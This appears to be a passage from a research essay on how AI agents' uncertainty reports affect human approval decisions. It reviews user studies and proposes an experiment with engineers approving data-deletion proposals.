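The experiment closest to the database case covers only one source of uncertainty, ambiguous input. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a game in which a person tells an AI which puzzle piece to place. The person can see the target pattern but not the pieces, so "the pink piece" may fit several of them. The study had 210 people take the person's role. After each AI move, they could accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. Only 36% of the moves were right.

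The researchers kept the moves the same and changed what people saw. Some read the AI's original message, which often just repeated the instruction. Others also read a precise description of the piece it had placed. Two more groups read that description with expressions of doubt added to some moves. For one of these groups, the researchers used the correct answers to add doubt only to wrong moves, about half of them. For the other, they added doubt whenever the AI's stated probabilities were spread widely over the pieces. A final group read the original messages but could see the board. The last column of the table uses the engineer's formula, in which 70% of proposals are right, to show what people with the same habits would earn on the database.

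| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Engineer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | −1.5 |
| With a precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.4 |
| With a description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 1.9 |
| With a description, and hedges from the AI's own signal | 60.1% | 50.2% | −0.3 |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 1.8 |

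With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The precise description helped a lot, even though it didn't express any uncertainty. It let people compare the piece it described with the one they had asked for. An agent that writes "I will delete the orders table that nobody has written to since March" lets the requester make the same kind of comparison, even if the agent hasn't detected that the request was ambiguous.

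Well-placed hedges helped people decide about as well as those who could see the board. This is the best evidence so far that reporting doubt can improve decisions. However, those hedges were placed using an answer key, which no real agent has, and hedges based on the AI's own signal did not help. Of the 42 moves they marked, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with the 64% expected from marking moves at random. When the AI hedged on a right move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. When it failed to hedge on a wrong one, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people found the lack of a hedge reassuring. Overall, people who saw these hedges did no better than people who had only the description, and possibly worse, though the differences between these two groups were not significant.

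The AI's stated uncertainty doesn't always rise when it makes more errors. When Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, the models they tested reported more uncertainty. When they added look-alike pieces instead, errors rose from 19% to 50% but stated uncertainty barely changed, because the models tended to settle on one of the look-alikes. The engineer could face the same problem if an agent choosing between two similar tables picked the wrong one and reported little doubt.

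People's choices only partly suited the problem. Adding the well-placed hedges to the description lowered the share of moves they accepted from 63.8% to 50.6%. The share where they gave a more specific instruction, the obvious remedy for an ambiguous request, rose from 10.8% to 17.0%, which accounts for about half of that drop. Undoing the move or asking for an explanation accounts for the rest. The choices had no effect on the recorded game, so the study can't show whether they would have led to the right piece.

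### When a report replaces checking

The clearest effect of richer reports in these experiments was that fewer people checked all the evidence. In the fact-checking study, 83% of people given only a certainty figure opened all the evidence, compared with 55% of those who had the uncertainty explained. The share was almost the same, 57%, among those who had the verdict explained, so people seem to have relied on either kind of explanation in place of reading some of the evidence.

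Villavicencio and colleagues found a similar drop. People who saw uncertainty for each reasoning step clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and they also searched the web less. The exact percentages warrant some caution, because the margin of error for another link-click figure in the paper extends above 100%. Compared with a single score for the whole answer, the step-by-step display significantly reduced only how often people said they had used the links.

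A single number can have this effect too. Before their chatbot experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, one of whom took high confidence to mean that the system had already "double-checked" its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

Checking less isn't always harmful. Naming a source is meant to spare the engineer checks that won't help, and in the fact-checking study, Warren and colleagues found no significant increase in the use of wrong advice among people who read less evidence. The step-by-step display may also have directed people's searches better. People who saw it searched the web on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while people who saw no uncertainty showed no significant difference. This didn't raise accuracy, probably because the questions were too hard to settle by searching. One participant who described checking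 carefully and feeling very confident got half the answers wrong.

In the database example, though, a drop of this size would outweigh the benefit of the label. In the earlier case with two sources of doubt, an engineer who runs the checks in the best order gains 4.5 points per proposal without a label and 5 with a perfect one. If the engineer approves whatever they don't check, each unchecked proposal loses 2 points on average. With 83% of proposals checked and no label, the average is 0.83 × 4.5 − 0.17 × 2 = 3.4. With a perfect label and only 55% checked, it is 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 2 = 1.85. Opening a document in an experiment differs from ordering a test at work, and a sensible engineer would skip the least useful checks first. But the label in this example adds only half a point per checked proposal, so a small drop in checking would cancel the gain.

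The loss would be worst where the agent has overlooked a problem, since only the engineer's own checking could then reveal it.

### Were the experiments fair to structured reports?

Most of these experiments gave people nothing useful to do with the source of the AI's uncertainty. Participants who had to estimate a cost could only move their estimate towards the AI's or away from it. Those who checked claims could use the verdict or do more research, and they were offered the same two documents whatever the reason for the doubt. None of the experiments offered different checks for different sources of uncertainty, so a label couldn't help anyone avoid a wasted check. The lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence about whether structured reports would help an engineer who can choose between reading a query log, asking the requester and getting a colleague's review.

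Easy access to the evidence may also have hidden a benefit. In the fact-checking study, the evidence was one click away, and people in early trials read it so closely that they ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI's output. Knowing which check to run should matter more when each check takes a day.

Lack of training is a less convincing explanation. Participants saw only eight or ten cases, usually without learning whether the AI had been right, while an engineer who handles hundreds of deletions could learn that "ambiguous request" is a reliable label and "missing log" is not. But experience can also make people careless, as users' near-automatic approval of Claude Code's permission requests suggests. Most of the clinicians surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues wanted to review ambiguity and ignorance differently,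 but none of them had to make a decision with such a report, so the survey doesn't settle whether the distinction would help them decide better.

### A direct test

A fair experiment would use engineers who approve changes to real systems. Each engineer would judge the same 40 proposals to delete data, 28 of them right, and every proposal would come with the same accurate figure, a 70% chance of being right. The experimenters would plant one of four sources of doubt in each proposal, using each source equally often. The engineer could ask the requester, pull a log, try the deletion on a copy or have a colleague retrace the reasoning. Each check would take 2 points off the engineer's score and resolve only the matching source of doubt. Engineers would be paid by their score and would start with practice cases that show them the outcome.

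Five groups would separate the possible explanations:

- *Number only*: the 70%, with advice to run the checks one at a time until one settles the matter.
- *True source*: the 70% and the planted source.
- *Unreliable source*: the same, but the label is right only half the time, and the engineers know this.
- *Plain prose*: the 70% and a paragraph of similar length about the table, with no source of doubt.
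- *Named check*: the 70% and the check to run, with no reason given.

As in the earlier example with four sources, an engineer should earn 2 per proposal with only the number and 5 with a true label. If the label is right half the time, an engineer who starts with the check it points to and continues to the others if that one settles nothing should earn 3. An engineer who instead refuses the proposal when the first check settles nothing should earn only 1.5, less than with no label. Earnings in the group with unreliable labels would therefore show whether people use a label as a starting point or as a substitute for further checking.

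The experiment includes a plain-prose group because both kinds of explanation in the fact-checking study led people to read less. If engineers in the plain-prose group also check less, the cause is the length or fluency of the text. If the named-check group does as well as the true-source group, developers could leave out the explanation and have the agent recommend a next step.

The experiment should also include a few proposals with a serious problem that the report doesn't mention, such as breaking a rule against touching the backups. The experimenters would count how often each group finds the problem. Structured reports could lead to better decisions on the 40 ordinary proposals and still be too dangerous to use if engineers who receive them miss many more of these hidden problems. The overall score should therefore weight such problems by about how often they occur at work and how much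 harm they do there.

If engineers' underlying averages vary with a standard deviation of about one point, the study would usually need only 25 engineers per group to detect a difference of one point per proposal, and about 100 per group to detect half a point. Recruiting that many engineers is harder than recruiting members of the public online, but a company that already runs an agent could spread the cases over several weeks of ordinary approvals, using copies of its databases.

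In a sixth group, the agent could run the named check itself and show the engineer only the updated probability. If these engineers earn as much and find as many of the hidden problems as those who see the true source, the company could keep the source inside the software and give the overseer one number.
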